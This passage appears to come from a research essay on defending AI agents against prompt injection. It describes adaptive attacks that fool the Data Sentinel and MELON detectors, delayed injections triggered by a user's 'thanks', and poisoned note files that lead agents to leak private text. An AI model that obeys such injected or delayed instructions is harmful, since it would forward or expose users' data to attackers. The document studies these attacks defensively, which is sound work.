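Two of the 12 defences are the most relevant to secret triggers because they also depend on something the attacker doesn't know. One of them, Data Sentinel, tells a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed an injected instruction instead, so the software flags the text. Nasr and colleagues found texts that let the separate model repeat the key but still made the main model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with an accuracy of over 80%.

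MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a hidden request to summarise the tool results in place of the user's request. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, the tool results probably caused them. An attack that did not exploit this design succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B. An attacker with full knowledge of MELON found text that told the model to ignore the injection if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

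The attacker didn't need to steal the secret in either case. An instruction key might fail in the same way. Suppose the harness signs the user's request for a summary, and the stranger's email says that the assistant can't read the remaining messages until it has forwarded the files. The forwarding instruction is unsigned, but the model might treat it as a necessary part of the signed request. No one has tested an instruction key against a program that keeps trying attacks like this one until one works.

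A secret safe-mode trigger might help against these attacks because they rely on feedback from the defended system, and a stranger who sends one email gets very little of it. The stranger could practise on a public copy of the model, but that copy wouldn't have the secret prefix, so an attack that worked on it might fail on the real assistant. How much protection this gives is unknown, and it would disappear if the stranger could sign up for the same assistant and practise on that.

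#### Newer models

The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones resist attacks better even before a defence is added. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Standard attacks on the undefended model succeeded less than 10% of the time. Adding PIGuard, a program that screens text for injections, cut that to 0.0%, but attacks adapted to PIGuard succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time on banking tasks. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

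An attack success rate of 8.2% is much lower than 96%, though the two figures come from different models and different attacks. It is still higher than the rate for the standard attacks with no defence. So even for a newer model, a success rate of zero on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that the agent is safe.

How specific the user's request is also matters. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, but 13.9% of the time when the request spelled everything out. People give agents long tasks largely to avoid spelling everything out, so a protective trigger tested only on precise requests could seem much more effective than it would be in use.

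### Instructions that wait

Most tests give the model an injected instruction and check whether it obeys. But an attacker can write an instruction that takes effect only when a condition is met later. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections by their design, points out that such an instruction stays inactive if the test never meets its condition. Passing the test then doesn't show that the model can resist the attack.

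Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured how well this works on agents. They wrote 896 pairs of attacks, each pair with the same goal and in the same document. One version gave the instruction outright, and the other told the agent to act once the user said something specific, such as "thanks". With the second version, the assistant in the inbox example would write a good summary, then forward the files after the user thanked it.

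Both versions ran for two turns, with the same second user message. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made the harmful tool call.

| Model | Immediate instruction | Delayed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
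| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Grok-4.20 never obeyed an immediate injected instruction but obeyed about a third of the delayed ones. Delayed instructions worked best when triggered by closing remarks like "thanks" and "bye", which succeeded 59.6% of the time on Grok. Users are also least likely to be watching at that point. The two Qwen models resisted both immediate and delayed instructions well.

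Szczepaniak and colleagues also tried the attack on nine commercial agents, including coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The delayed version succeeded in 43–83% of trials and the immediate version in at most 3%. They ran only 30 trials of each version per product. Several of the products used small, fast models, so these figures don't describe the companies' best systems.

#### The trained defence

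Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model followed none of the immediate instructions in this test. It did follow 11.8% of the delayed ones, always in the second turn, while the undefended model followed 27.3%. Szczepaniak and colleagues explain that by the second turn the instruction has moved from the untrusted data into the conversation history, which the model treats as trusted.

That may not be the whole explanation, since the harness presumably keeps the old tool result and its marker in the history, where the model could in principle still treat it as data. The model's training may also have rarely or never shown an instruction becoming active in a later turn. However, extra training on delayed attacks helped only a little, and the retrained model still obeyed 9.6% of them.

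A delayed injection is much like a backdoor that the attacker plants without training the model. It has a trigger and a hidden behaviour, but both are written in an email instead of stored in the model's weights. An agent with a protective trigger could therefore be subject to two conditional rules at once, one from its owner and one from the attacker.

For a safe mode, a trigger in every turn probably isn't enough, because the training also has to cover conversations in which an old instruction becomes relevant. An instruction key looks better in theory, because the user's "thanks" would carry a signature and the stranger's instruction would not, so a model that had learned the rule properly would still ignore the instruction. But over a long conversation, the model would have to keep track of which text was signed. Neither Suo's tests nor FATH's included delayed attacks.

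Screening documents on arrival works better against delayed instructions than against immediate ones, at least once the detector has been trained on examples. After retraining, two existing detectors cut the success rate of delayed attacks from 34.3% to about 8%, but let through 8–13% of immediate attacks, all of which Meta-SecAlign had blocked. The unusual wording that gets a delayed instruction past the model also makes it easier for a detector to spot. An operator could use both a detector and Meta-SecAlign, although these tests didn't include attackers who reworded their instructions to avoid the detector.

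### Attacks through saved files

An agent that keeps notes can carry an attack from one session to the next. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, built the ClawTrojan benchmark to test this. It contains 339 attacks on agents that work in a folder of local files. (Tan, Dou and colleagues are a different group from the Tan and colleagues who proposed open control tokens.)

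In one example, a project note says that release reports need a short diagnostic section. Later, a settings file defines that section as text copied from the user's private notes. Neither file contains anything that looks like an attack, but when the user asks for a release report, the agent follows what look like the project's own rules and puts private text into a shared document.

With GPT-5.4, 95.5% of the malicious steps succeeded, and in 89.1% of the attacks every step did. No attacks on the same model succeeded in Tan and colleagues' trials of AgentDojo and InjecAgent. But Tan and colleagues tested each attack on GPT-5.4 and repaired those that failed, so the 95.5% comes from attacks selected to work on that model. Other models did only slightly better, with 90.1% for GLM-5.1 and 88.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This suggests that the attacks aren't specific to GPT-5.4, although Tan and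 colleagues also used GLM-5.1 for some of their checks.

ClawTrojan doesn't show how a defence-trained model would perform. It reports a success rate of 93.8% for StruQ as a defence, but it used only a prompt template that separates instructions from data, on a model with no StruQ training.

The defence that worked best was DASGuard, Tan and colleagues' own system. It labels each piece of text with its source, checks each file before the agent saves it, and removes instructions from untrusted sources. It cut the attack success rate to 15.8%. Without the source labels, the rate went back up to 92.7%, so nearly all of the benefit came from them. DASGuard also interfered with 13% of harmless steps, and Tan and colleagues have not tested it against attackers who know how it works.

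Saved files could be a serious problem for an instruction key. Suppose the email assistant copies a line from the stranger's message into its notes, and the harness treats those notes as the user's. The next time the harness builds a prompt, it might sign the stranger's words itself, so the attacker wouldn't need to steal, guess or imitate the key. The harness could avoid this by recording the source of every copied line, but the agent may also paraphrase the message, which makes the source much harder to trace. ROPE's proof has a similar gap, because it assumes that the user's records stay clean.

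A safe-mode trigger doesn't rely on the source of the text, but the model would have to be suspicious of its own notes and settings, most of which it needs to follow to do its job.

### How small risks add up

In a long task, an agent may meet many injected instructions. Suppose it has a 2% chance of obeying each one, which is about Meta-SecAlign's rate on the standard AgentDojo attacks. If the exposures are independent, the chance that it obeys at least one of 50 is

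1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 = 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. At ALICE's rate of 0.31%, the chance would be about 14%. These sums count injections, not documents, and most emails contain no injection at all. But an assistant that reads a public inbox every day could reach 50 fairly quickly, particularly if somebody is targeting it.

False alarms add up in the same way. Szczepaniak and colleagues' detector checks a document in overlapping 15-word pieces and flags the whole document if any piece looks suspicious. They calculate that if each piece had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 98% of harmless 2,000-word documents. An agent that wrongly refused 2% of its steps would finish only about 36% of 50-step tasks without a refusal.

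#### Why exposures may not be independent

The 64% depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Let p₁ be the chance of failure at the first exposure, and let each later p be the chance of failure at that exposure if the agent has resisted all the earlier ones. The exact chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₅₀)

Even if every exposure has a 2% chance of failure when considered by itself, the total can be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

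Suppose each email a stranger sends has a 2% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one of 50 emails succeeds would still be 2% if the stranger sent the same email every time to an assistant that always reacted to it in the same way, because every attempt would have the same result as the first. It would be 100% if the stranger sent 50 different wordings in random order and exactly one of them always worked, since each email would have a 2% chance of being that one.

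Real attackers are probably closer to the second case, because they can change the wording after each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. The agent's memory can have the same effect, because a delayed instruction that did nothing on Monday may still be in the conversation or saved notes on Friday. Once someone finds a wording that works, it may work on every assistant that uses the same model, so failures could come in clusters across many customers.

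Relying on a trigger means that a single fault can make the defence fail against many injections. If a software fault drops the prefix, or later fine-tuning weakens the model's response to it, the assistant loses its protection against all 50 injections. The same would happen if the model contained an attacker's own backdoor and the injections included that backdoor's trigger. An average failure rate of 2% could therefore mean either that each assistant fails 2% of the time or that 2% of assistants have no working protection. Pooling test results from many assistants would hide the difference, so an operator would need to attack the same assistant repeatedly, over tasks as long as the real ones.
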